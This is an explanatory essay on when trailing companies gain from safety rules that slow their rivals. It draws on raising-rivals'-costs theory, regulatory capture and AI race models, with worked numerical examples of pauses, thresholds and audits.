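# When trailing companies back safety rules that would slow their rivals

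## How a safety rule can help a company that is behind

A safety rule makes the companies it covers spend money or lose time. If it burdens leading companies more than trailing ones, the trailing ones can gain from it, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Elon Musk's position in March 2023 is an example. Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 belonged to OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded and left in 2018. On 9 March, a few weeks before signing, he had founded X.AI, apparently to compete with OpenAI. The company's filing surfaced only in April, according to IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023).

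X.AI was then a trailing company, meaning a firm behind the market or technical leader at the time. A firm that trails one year may lead the next, and its interest in a given rule can reverse as a result. OpenAI held the frontier, the most capable technology that any firm has at a given date. A halt above GPT-4 would have delayed OpenAI's next model while leaving X.AI free to build models up to GPT-4's level. None of this shows why Musk signed. He also funded the institute behind the letter, so his worry may well predate the company, and most of the letter's more than 31,000 other signatures presumably came from people with no AI company to protect.

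### Costs, coalitions and capture

Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for a strategy in which a firm profits by making its competitors' production more expensive or slower. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, contrast it with predatory pricing, where a firm sells at low prices, at a loss if necessary, to drive competitors out. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't need to take such losses. Competitors whose costs go up soon cut their output, so the firm can raise its price or take over customers straight away, even if those competitors survive. The firm's own costs may rise too, but the strategy is still profitable, roughly, if the price rises by more than the firm's average cost. Firms can raise rivals' costs through exclusive contracts, advertising wars or public rules such as mandatory product standards. Salop and Scheffman noted that such a standard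 may shut rivals out at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

The timber company Weyerhaeuser profited from a rule that restricted its own logging. In the early 1990s, US courts and regulators protected the northern spotted owl by closing more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers. Weyerhaeuser had its own timberland and restricted logging on 320,000 acres of it. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the company's first-quarter earnings rose 81 per cent from a year earlier, to $86.6 million. It also employed biologists to look for more owl habitat on land it didn't own. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, by the economist Bruce Yandle, recounts the case, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

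A firm's compliance cost is the money or time it spends following a rule. Some compliance costs rise with each unit sold, while others are fixed, such as the price of an audit. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that theorists of raising rivals' costs have mostly studied per-unit costs. Fixed costs matter at least as much for safety rules, because the same audit takes up a far larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large one's.

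A company that wants such a rule seldom succeeds by asking for it in its own name. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which Yandle wrote in 1983 while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, describes a coalition that does better. Baptists lobby for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking. Bootleggers back the same laws because they shut down competing sellers. "Bootleggers and Baptists" now refers to any coalition in which one side wants a rule for profit and the other wants it on principle.

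Bootleggers and Baptists want the same law but not quite the same thing from it. Bootleggers don't want people to drink less on Sundays, so, as Yandle later added, they care about a rule's details, while Baptists may care only about the broad principle. The 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required costly scrubbers, which clean a plant's exhaust, at every new coal-fired power plant, including plants that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty, high-sulphur coal in the eastern states. Western miners had been selling a cleaner fuel, but a plant that has to buy a scrubber anyway has less reason to pay for cleaner coal. This is perhaps the closest of Yandle's cases to a trailing company's position, because the eastern producers were behind on cleanliness, which was what the law was about.

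Regulatory capture is a stronger charge, that regulation has been bent to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. People usually trace the idea to George Stigler's 1971 article. *The theory of economic regulation* argued that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. One of its examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since Congress created the board in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, observe that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article and that "as a rule" claims too much. Industries often fight costly rules and lose, and within about a decade of the article the United States had deregulated its airlines and much of its trucking.

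Stigler argues that politics gives small firms more influence than their market share would, so a company that is behind in the market can still do well in the legislature. For example, when the US government gave out rights to import cheap foreign oil in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8 per cent.

### The leader's story and the trailing company's story

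Most discussion of regulatory capture is about market leaders, which back rules that bind every competitor because they can afford to comply and newcomers cannot. Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: the requirement that drug makers prove new drugs safe and effective, which large companies meet far more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many small banks closed or sold up. R Street Institute, a think tank sceptical of regulation, applies the same reasoning to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers. Opinion writers have made the same argument about Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* draws a comparison with brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so expensive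 that no generic drug could get through it, and Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argues for scepticism whenever the head of an incumbent firm asks for more regulation.

A trailing company can benefit from backing a leader-only rule, one that by its wording or its effect binds only the firms in front. While the rule slows those firms, the company can catch up. The rule doesn't need to be expensive for small firms to help the company, and if the company is small itself, it would much prefer a rule that isn't.

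These two stories predict support for different rules, though people confuse them because both end with a company gaining from a safety rule. A leader who wants to keep entrants out should favour licences and costly audits and oppose exemptions for small developers. A trailing company should want those exemptions, with the threshold set just above its own size. By that test Amodei fits the leader's story rather badly, since according to Lawfare he has repeatedly said that rules should spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. The test isn't decisive, because a leader may worry less about start-ups than about the company in second place, which a small-firm exemption wouldn't help. A company in second place could also, in principle, gain both ways from a rule that slows the leader and is too expensive for companies further behind.

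In September 2026, critics disagreed about whether the same proposal would help the leading AI companies or those behind them. Amodei had called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites critics who warned that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents. *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means roughly "five men stage an AI doomsday play", argued that a slowdown suits Musk's xAI because it is chasing the leaders. It attributed Amodei's position to Anthropic's coming share sale and Altman's to OpenAI's losses, and said Jensen Huang opposed the slowdown because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips. Because such a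 motive can be found for everyone on both sides, finding one is weak evidence of why any of them took their position.

### Pauses, thresholds and liability rules

The 2023 letter called for a pause, oversight of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. Most proposals for AI safety rules include at least one of these measures.

A pause halts the development of more capable systems for a set time or until a condition is met. It can fall harder on the leader if it sets a capability limit, because the leader reaches that limit first. A pause on systems more capable than GPT-4, for example, would have let other laboratories catch up. If every laboratory instead had to stop at its current level, the pause would bind all competitors equally, and the leader would keep its lead until the pause ended.

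Pacing is a milder approach that means deliberately slowing, but not necessarily stopping, the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It can slow one firm more than another even with no government involved. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking firms that share the risk of a disaster. In the pacing strategy they study, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety work can handle and then waits, while the firm behind keeps racing.

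A threshold is the size, revenue, computing power or capability above which a rule applies. If legislators set it just below the leader's level, only the leader pays to comply. If they set it low and require an expensive audit, the rule favours the leader instead.

A liability rule makes a company pay for harm its product causes, and the leader may pay most because it has the most users who could be harmed. If danger grows with capability, the leader also has the most dangerous product. But liability can also favor the leader, since a judgment it could pay out of a month's revenue might bankrupt a small developer. Liability appeals to some people who dislike rules that require advance approval, including David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The European Union's strict product liability rules start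 on 9 December 2026.

### Four questions

Arguments about a trailing company and a safety rule usually involve four questions, and people who have answered one tend to assume they have settled the rest.

1. Does the rule benefit the trailing company?
2. Did that benefit cause the company's support?
3. Did the company's support change the outcome?
4. Is the rule good for society?

Whether a company benefits from a rule depends on what the rule is compared with. *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, an essay by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, describes a hypothetical industry that persuades its regulator to adopt a rule costing billions of dollars instead of one costing tens of billions. The industry is better off than if it had kept quiet, but worse off than with no rule. A trailing company that supports a moderate bill because it fears a harsher one is in the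 same position, and it may gain nothing from the bill's effect on its rivals.

A company's gain from a rule is also poor evidence of its motive for supporting the rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation moves money from somebody to somebody else, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find some. They accept a charge of capture only with evidence that the industry intended to push policy away from the public interest, acted on that intent, and was effective enough to explain much of the shift. That last condition, which belongs to the third question, is hard to meet. Lobbying is easy to observe, but as The Regulatory Review explains, showing that it influenced a regulator requires knowing what the regulator would have done without it.

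The fourth question is about a rule's merits, meaning its expected benefits and costs to society, regardless of who proposed it. The story of the bootleggers doesn't settle whether bars should close on Sundays. Carpenter and Moss distinguish two degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, special interests have made the regulation worse than it could have been, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common. A rule may also serve both an industry and the public, a possibility that Carrigan and Coglianese fault Stigler for neglecting.

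A mathematical model can show that a trailing company could gain from a safety rule, and under what conditions, but not that any real company noticed. Legal texts show whom a rule binds. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler took that wording as proof that the railways had influenced the law, though few statutes show such influence so clearly.

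Case histories get closer to motive because they can draw on private letters. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, arguing that the commission it had created would satisfy the public while supervising the railways almost in name only. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows what one man with a stake in the outcome expected of the commission, not what the commission went on to do.

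Statistical studies can show whether a pattern holds across many firms or places, but more than one motive will often fit it. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where railways carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks. This suggests the railways' influence, but Carrigan and Coglianese note that long hauls are also likely in thinly populated states, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people and a public-spirited legislature might allow it anyway.

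Researchers can study how listeners respond by giving people advice from someone who stands to gain from it, telling only some of them about the stake, and measuring how far each group follows the advice. The results are evidence about whether a trailing company's support is likely to move a policymaker, and about how often listeners reject good advice because of who gave it.

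## Market models: when a costly rule raises the trailing firm's profit

The theory of raising rivals' costs began with market leaders. Salop and Scheffman's 1983 model has one dominant firm and a "fringe" of competitors, each too small to move the market price. The small firms keep producing until another unit would cost them as much as it sells for, and the dominant firm serves the remaining customers. A rule that raises the small firms' costs makes them produce less, which leaves more customers for the dominant firm.

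Whether this is worth the dominant firm's own compliance costs depends a good deal on the customers. Suppose a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) by M, and the dominant firm's average cost by A. The dominant firm gains if

M / A > 1 + e / [(1 − s) × f]

Here s is the dominant firm's market share, and e and f are the percentages by which demand falls and the small firms' supply grows when the price rises by 1%. If the dominant firm has half the market, e is 1 and f is 2, the right-hand side is 2, so the rule must cost the small firms more than twice as much per unit as it costs the dominant firm. The rule only has to cost the small firms more than the dominant one if customers would buy the same amount at any price, but no such rule can raise the dominant firm's profit if they would all leave at the slightest price increase.

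The firm that gains doesn't have to be the largest. Salop and Scheffman (1987), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, showed that a firm can profit by raising rivals' costs even without market power in the classical sense. Oster (1982), in *The Strategic Use of Regulatory Investment by Industry Sub-Groups*, had already applied the idea to groups within an industry, treating lobbying for regulation as an investment that one group of firms makes at the expense of another. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, credit that paper as important earlier work connecting lobbying for favourable rules with private tactics against competitors, which economists had mostly studied separately. When an industry is divided in this way, the useful question is which firms support the rule, not whether the industry does, and the group investing in it can be one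 that is behind.

### Two firms and one rule

The simplest model with a trailing firm has two companies selling the same product. Each chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise. Economists call this Cournot competition. Let the price be 100 minus total output, and let firm 1 sell q₁ units at a cost of c₁ each, while firm 2 sells q₂ at c₂. Firm 1's profit is its sales times its margin:

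q₁ × (100 − q₁ − q₂ − c₁)

If firm 1 sells one more unit it earns the margin on that unit, but it also pushes the price down by 1 on all the units it was selling already. It should therefore expand until the margin equals q₁:

100 − q₁ − q₂ − c₁ = q₁, which gives q₁ = (100 − c₁ − q₂) / 2

Firm 2 reasons in the same way, so q₂ = (100 − c₂ − q₁) / 2. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

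q₁ = (100 − 2c₁ + c₂) / 3

Because the margin equals q₁, firm 1's profit is simply q₁ squared.

If a safety rule adds a to firm 1's unit cost and b to firm 2's, firm 1's sales change by (b − 2a) / 3, so it gains only if b is more than twice a. A firm's own cost increase counts double because the firm cuts its output and its rival responds by producing more. The condition doesn't depend on which firm had lower costs to begin with, provided both stay in business. The two firms can't both satisfy it, and a rule that adds the same amount to each firm's unit cost makes both worse off.

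Suppose the leader's unit cost is 0 and the trailing firm's is 10. The table compares two rules. "Consumers' surplus" is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, which in this model is half the square of total output.

| | No rule | Rule adds 12 to leader, 4 to trailing firm | Rule adds 7 to leader, 4 to trailing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 36.7 | 42.0 | 40.3 |
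| Leader's profit | 1,344 | 900 | 1,111 |
| Trailing firm's profit | 711 | 784 | 693 |
| Consumers' surplus | 2,006 | 1,682 | 1,780 |
| Total | 4,061 | 3,366 | 3,585 |

The first rule raises the trailing firm's profit by 73, despite the cost of complying. The second lowers that profit by 18, even though it still costs the leader nearly twice as much as it costs the trailing firm. The results differ because the first rule raises the price by 5.3 and the trailing firm's unit cost by 4, while the second raises the price by only 3.7. This is Salop and Scheffman's test, applied to the trailing firm instead of the dominant firm.

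A rule that is harder on the leader therefore doesn't necessarily raise the trailing company's profit. A trailing company that must also comply gains only if the rule raises the leader's unit cost by much more than its own. A company below the rule's threshold gains from any increase in the leader's unit cost, because its own cost doesn't change. If the first rule exempted the trailing firm, that firm's profit would be about 940.

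### Is the rule worth having?

The first rule costs consumers and firms together about 695. The two firms spend 472 of this on compliance. About 210 is the value to buyers of the units they no longer buy, and the remaining 13 comes from some production moving to the firm with the higher underlying cost.

The harm the rule prevents may offset that loss. Suppose each unit sold does a fixed amount of harm to outsiders and the rule removes all of it. The firms sold 63.3 units before the rule, so the rule benefits society overall only if the harm was more than about 11 per unit. With harm of 20 per unit, society is better off by about 572, and with harm of 5 it is worse off by about 378. The trailing firm gains 73 in both cases because its profit depends on the two firms' costs and on demand, which the harm to outsiders does not affect. Knowing that the firm would gain therefore doesn't help decide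 whether to pass the rule.

Salop and colleagues also accept that a rule can serve both the public and an industry, but they think the model can exclude this kind of profit-seeking as an explanation when a rule couldn't plausibly have raised rivals' costs. That wouldn't prove that the rule serves the public.

The trailing firm's interest may be more informative about the choice between two versions of a rule. Suppose both rules in the table would remove the harm completely. The second is better because it costs society about 477 instead of 695, but the trailing firm would lobby for the first. A policymaker therefore has some reason to ask why a trailing company insists on the more expensive way to reach the same level of safety.

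### Costs that don't depend on sales

The example so far has only per-unit costs, such as an AI company's cost of screening each query for dangerous requests. Fixed costs, such as the cost of audits, work differently in the model.

A firm that pays the same audit fee however much it sells has no reason to sell less. Suppose a rule makes the leader alone pay 500 for an audit. The leader still sells 36.7 units at the same price, and its profit falls by more than a third, to 844. The trailing firm's profit stays at 711. The trailing firm would benefit only if the expense made the leader withdraw, postpone a product or invest less.

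If both firms must pay for the audit, the trailing one may be forced out. If the audit costs 800, the trailing firm would lose 89 by staying, so it leaves. The leader then has the market to itself, sells 50 units at a price of 50, and earns 2,500, or 1,700 after paying for the audit. It earned 1,344 before the rule. In this example, any audit costing between about 711 and 1,156 drives out the trailing firm and leaves the leader better off, even though the rule is the same for both.

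Johnstone (1999), in *Environmental Policies and Industrial Competitiveness*, draws the same distinction for pollution rules. Citing a 1997 study by Markusen, he reports that rules that raise fixed costs mainly affect which firms enter and leave a market, while rules that raise variable costs mainly affect how much each firm produces. Many rules raise both kinds of cost. Scrubbers, for instance, are expensive to install and to run.

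Evidence from other industries mostly indicates that regulation hurts smaller firms more. Heyes (2009), in the survey *Is environmental regulation bad for competition?*, concludes that environmental rules can favour large firms over small ones, raise concentration and discourage entry. Moorman, Du and Mela (2005), in *The Effect of Standardized Information on Firm Survival and Marketing Strategies*, tabulate earlier studies which found that worker safety standards hurt large unionised firms less than small non-unionised ones, and that Congress's ban on radio and television cigarette advertising hurt smaller tobacco companies more. But Pashigian (1983), in *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*, pointed out that inspectors may visit small plants less often and look less carefully, which favours those plants. A legal exemption for small plants favours them more reliably.

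Fixed costs can also keep new firms out of a market. Suppose a third company, with a unit cost of 10 like the trailing firm's, could enter the market for 350. If it did, the trailing firm's profit would fall from 711 to 400, and the newcomer would also earn 400, leaving it 50 after its entry cost. If a safety rule required every firm to buy an audit costing 60, the newcomer would lose 10 by entering, so it would stay out. The trailing firm would then earn 651 after paying for its own audit, instead of 400. Keeping the newcomer out is therefore enough reason for both the trailing firm and the leader to support the rule, even though the trailing firm has no advantage over the leader in complying.

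Salop and colleagues argue that firms seeking such rules should prefer to aim them at newcomers, because keeping a newcomer out is a "better buy". An established company will spend money to defeat a rule that threatens its profits, while a company that hasn't yet built anything has much less to lose.

### Products that aren't quite the same

The two firms in the example sell identical products, so customers can easily switch between them. Suppose instead that each unit the leader sells lowers the trailing firm's price by only half as much as each unit the trailing firm sells. By the same algebra, the trailing firm then gains only if the rule raises the leader's unit cost by more than four times as much as its own. The rule that added 12 to the leader's unit cost and 4 to the trailing firm's would now hurt the trailing firm. If the products were unrelated, the trailing firm would pick up none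 of the leader's customers, so no ratio would be large enough for it to gain.

Safety may also make the product more attractive to buyers, a possibility Salop and colleagues set aside. If the rule that added 7 and 4 also made buyers willing to pay 2 more for either firm's product, the trailing firm would gain from it after all. If a common rule added 4 to each firm's costs and buyers would pay more than 4 extra, both firms would gain without either needing to harm the other.

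The result also depends on whether firms compete on quantity or on price. Suppose the products are again identical, but the firms compete by undercutting each other's prices. The leader, with a unit cost of 0, can take every customer by charging just under 10, the trailing firm's unit cost. If the rule adds 12 to the leader's cost and 4 to the trailing firm's, their costs become 12 and 14. The leader still takes every customer, but at a much thinner margin. The trailing firm gains only if the rule raises the leader's cost above its own.

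### Who would pay for the rule

A trailing firm that would gain from a rule still has to get it passed. In one version of their model, Salop and colleagues have the two sides bid for the regulator's decision through lobbying, litigation and campaign money. They assume the regulator adopts a rule only if its supporters gain more than its opponents lose, that is, only if it raises the industry's total profits.

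By this standard the trailing firm in the example would fail, because it would pay at most 73 for the rule that adds 12 and 4, while the leader would pay up to 444 to stop it. In the two-firm quantity model, the smaller firm always gains less than the larger one loses, unless the rule is so harsh that it reverses their sizes. A leader more than twice its rival's size, however, can gain more from a small cost imposed only on the rival than the rival loses. If lobbying were purely an auction, trailing companies would rarely win.

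Policymakers have views of their own, so legislation isn't purely an auction. In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), the political scientist Amanda Kennard models climate policy with a policymaker who has a preferred level of regulation but also values campaign contributions. Two competing firms offer her contributions in return for more or less regulation. Once she has chosen the level, the firms compete on quantity, as in the example above.

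The firms differ in what Kennard calls "green capital", meaning anything that makes it cheaper for a firm to adapt, such as newer machinery or access to hydroelectric power. If the level of regulation is r and a firm's green capital is F, regulation adds r/F to its unit cost. Setting r at 12, with green capital of 1 for one firm and 3 for the other, gives the rule that adds 12 and 4. A firm gains if it has more than twice its rival's green capital, which is the same factor of two. In Kennard's model the firms have identical costs before regulation, so neither starts behind, but a different starting cost wouldn't change the condition. A company that trails in its market can therefore still gain from a rule if it can comply cheaply enough relative to its rival.

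In Kennard's model, the greener firm has the advantage and offers the policymaker money for stricter rules, while its rival offers her money against them. If she sees no value in regulation, she doesn't regulate. As her preferred level of regulation falls towards zero, so does the greener firm's contribution, but its rival keeps paying to stop the greener firm from tempting her. A company that wants a rule to hurt its rivals therefore depends on someone in power wanting the rule for other reasons. This is close to Yandle's account of why bootleggers need Baptists.

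Kennard also finds that making compliance cheaper for the dirtier firm can lead to weaker regulation, even though cheaper rules might seem easier to pass. The change narrows the gap between the two firms, so the greener firm has less reason to lobby for regulation.

With more than two firms, the factor of two no longer always applies. *The Enemy of My Enemy* shows in its appendix that among N competitors, a firm gains if its rivals' unit cost increases add up to more than N times its own. If all its rivals face the same increase, that increase has to be more than 1.5 times the firm's own in a market of three, but only more than 1.1 times in a market of eleven. The factor stays at two when a rule places a higher cost on one leader and the same lower cost on every other firm. If the other firms' costs each go up by 4, the leader's has to go up by more than 8, however many firms there are, and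 all the leader's competitors share the benefit.

It is even harder for a trailing firm that has to comply to gain from the rule when some competitors are exempt. Suppose an exempt foreign company sells in the same market. For the trailing firm to gain, the leader's cost must then rise by more than three times as much as the trailing firm's, because the foreign company takes some of the customers the leader gives up. If the leader's cost rose by 12 and the trailing firm's by 4, the trailing firm's profit would not change. The foreign company gains whatever the ratio.

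### What these models leave out

These models assume that everyone knows in advance what a rule will cost each firm, but real companies often don't. Colorado's voters approved a renewable energy standard in 2004, although local utilities opposed it, including the largest, Xcel Energy. According to Kennard, Xcel then discovered that the standard was a much heavier burden on its biggest competitors, whose gas plants were older and less efficient. Xcel gained market share, changed sides, and joined a successful campaign for a stricter standard in 2007. It wasn't a trailing company, but any company could make the same mistake. If a large utility could misjudge its own interest in a rule about power plants, an AI company's position on a rule for systems nobody has built yet may not match its interest very closely either.

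The models also mostly treat technology as fixed. In the two-firm example, the leader's cost stays 12 higher permanently, although a leader with money might soon find a cheaper way to comply. In an extension in Kennard's appendix, firms can invest in green capital before the rule is chosen. When investment is cheap and costs both firms the same, the dirtier firm catches up and the cleaner firm no longer has a reason to lobby. When it costs them different amounts, a gap always remains, though the firm that started behind may end up ahead. In a 2006 paper, Puller found that competition can encourage this kind of investment, since a firm that develops a cleaner technology may persuade the regulator to require it of everyone. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, makes a related criticism of the usual estimates of compliance costs, which miss a rule's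 effects on entry and investment where fixed costs shape a market.

The two-firm model leaves out timing, which is a more serious gap for AI than for electricity because AI companies compete largely on how soon they reach the next level of capability. A six-month pause might decide who leads afterwards, even though it adds little to anyone's unit cost. The example also assumes that all the harm falls on outsiders. If a disaster would ruin the companies too, as in models of a race with a shared catastrophe, a trailing firm has a reason to want the rule that is unrelated to its rival's costs.

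## Race models: who gains from a pause

Race models include timing, which models of unit costs leave out. Each firm decides how fast to develop a technology, and a rule burdens a firm by delaying it. Several recent race models also include a possible disaster that would ruin every firm.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

The economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each adjust their development speed at any moment, anywhere between zero (a pause) and one (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk rises or stays the same as the firm moves further above the threshold.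 A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Only the leader's position affects the risk, so a follower adds no danger until it catches the leader. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety work catches up with them.

Each firm earns profit at the rate

exp(aA − bB)

Here A is the firm's own capability, B is its rival's, and exp means e raised to the power in brackets. Both a and b are positive, and a is larger, so both firms' profits grow when they advance together. If a is 0.10 and b is 0.09, one more unit of capability raises a firm's profit by about 10%, and one more unit for its rival lowers it by about 9%. Development costs nothing in the model, so the risk of disaster is the only reason to slow down.

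Fudenberg and Koh look for behaviour that is self-enforcing, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing its own plan alone. They sum up the danger of racing as a single constant rate, the "effective hazard", and find three regions:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is self-enforcing and lasting joint restraint isn't.
- If it is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both self-enforcing.
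- If it is above (1 − g)a, pacing is self-enforcing and racing isn't.

The lower limit is the profit growth that each of two tied firms gives up when both slow from full speed to g. Slowing together is worthwhile only if it avoids more risk than that. A firm that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)a, because its rival keeps advancing. If the risk avoided falls between these two amounts, both firms would be better off slowing together, but neither wants to slow alone.

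The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Fudenberg and Koh's. If a is 0.10, b is 0.09, safety work advances at half of racing speed, and the risk above the threshold is constant, the limits are 0.5% and 5% a month, or roughly 6% and 45% a year. Anywhere in that range, two firms that would both prefer to slow down can get stuck in a race. The range is wide because b is close to a, meaning that each firm's progress harms its rival nearly as much as it helps the firm.

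*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when the winner's advantage is large, players will race however big the catastrophe would be, because waiting is worth too little if it could mean coming second.

### The leader waits and the follower races

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader stops racing at a point it chooses, at or above the threshold, and waits until either safety work or the follower, which keeps racing, catches up. Once the firms are level and not too far above the threshold, they pause together until safety work catches up, then advance at the same speed as safety work.

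When companies slow down voluntarily, the leader at first slows down alone. It lets the follower catch up because a disaster would end the leader's profits too. Slowing down would hurt the follower, since the leader has less reason to wait for a rival that will take a long time to catch up.

If safety work is too far behind, the leader races forever, because by waiting it would lose too much growth and remain exposed to the existing danger in the meantime. Its decision to wait also depends on what it expects the follower to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, with a hazard between the two limits, a leader that lets a relentless rival draw level before racing again earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it never slows down. A trailing company that wants the leader to wait therefore has to convince the leader that it will slow down too once they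 are level.

When the risk is low, the leader won't wait, so a trailing company could get the same slowdown only through a law. Slowing down also protects the firms least when the risk is low, which should make a policymaker more suspicious of a trailing company that asks for such a law. The law might still protect everyone else, because the firms in this model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took society's losses into account.

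### Hidden progress

AI companies usually have internal models that the public hasn't seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability earns nothing and endangers nobody, and the rival can't see it.

Suppose two firms are level and both advance at the threshold's speed, which is a fraction g of full speed. Each will race forever if it catches the other cheating. If one firm secretly races for the L months before its rival can react, it gains a lead of (1 − g)L months of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but no faster, so the cheating firm keeps its lead. If g is one half and L is six, the lead is three months.

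If the risk is high enough, pacing is sustainable at any lag, because cheating is too dangerous to be worth it. At moderate risk, it is sustainable only up to a maximum lag. With the numbers above and firms discounting future profits by 2% a month, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum of about 3.5 months at a monthly risk of 0.75%, 7 months at 1%, and 19 months at 2%. Companies that want to pace can therefore gain by revealing their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators working inside the company.

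However, faster detection doesn't always help. In an earlier model, where a firm that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found in *Racing to Ruin* that very slow detection can make endless racing self-enforcing. But if the firms only moderately trust each other to be rational, speeding up detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain. Each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first.

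### A six-month pause in numbers

Fudenberg and Koh's profit function can also show what a compulsory pause would do to each firm. The following example is not theirs, and its numbers are only illustrative. Let a be 0.10 and b be 0.09, and let one unit of capability be a month's progress at full speed. The leader is six months ahead, so the follower starts at 0 and the leader at 6. That is a large lead by current standards. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

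At the start, the follower's profit rate is exp(−0.54), or 0.58, and the leader's is exp(0.60), or 1.82. The table shows their positions six months later, ignoring the risk of disaster.

| | Follower's capability | Leader's capability | Follower's profit rate | Leader's profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 6 | 12 | 0.62 | 1.93 |
| Only the leader pauses | 6 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Both pause | 0 | 6 | 0.58 | 1.82 |
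| Only the follower pauses | 0 | 12 | 0.34 | 3.32 |

Compared with no pause, a leader-only pause raises the follower's profit rate by 72% and cuts the leader's by 45%. A common pause lowers both by 6%, because it delays growth for both companies without changing the gap between them. On these numbers, a trailing company should lobby for a rule that stops only the leader and mildly oppose one that stops both. The leader loses about twice as much from a leader-only pause as the follower gains, so it would probably lobby harder.

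The numbers chosen affect the size of these effects but not their direction. A leader-only pause of m months multiplies the follower's profit rate by exp(bm), which is always more than 1, and a common pause multiplies it by exp(−(a − b)m), which is always less than 1. If b were 0.02, so that the firms hardly took business from each other, the leader-only pause would raise the follower's profit rate by only 13%, and the common pause would lower it by 38%.

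A capability limit can work like a leader-only pause, and the 2023 letter's limit at GPT-4 could have done so. In the example, if the limit were set at the leader's current level, the follower's profit rate would rise to 1.06 after six months. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits on AI development, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such limits would be good but weaker than other options, partly because developers could game the measure.

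Under one proposal, companies would wait 60 days before using a new model in their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that this would delay superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with the previous model. That is a modest delay for the world, but it could erase a lead of a few months if only the leader had to wait.

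### What could make the follower want a common pause

The follower loses so little from a common pause that a small benefit, such as a reduction in a high shared risk, could turn the loss into a gain. Suppose racing carries a 20% chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The follower gives up 6% of its profit rate for a common pause, so it gains if the pause brings the chance of disaster below roughly 15%. The leader gives up the same 6% and gains at the same point, so a follower that supports a common pause for this reason isn't exploiting its position.

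Shared risk alone doesn't make a common pause better for the follower than a leader-only one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the frontier, which stands still for six months under either pause. To prefer a common pause, the follower would have to regard its own progress as dangerous. The economist Li Gan (2026) models this for two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*, with a follower that learns about safety half as fast as the leader. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27% if both do. By joining the pause, the follower would give up a year's progress to reduce the risk by only two percentage points.

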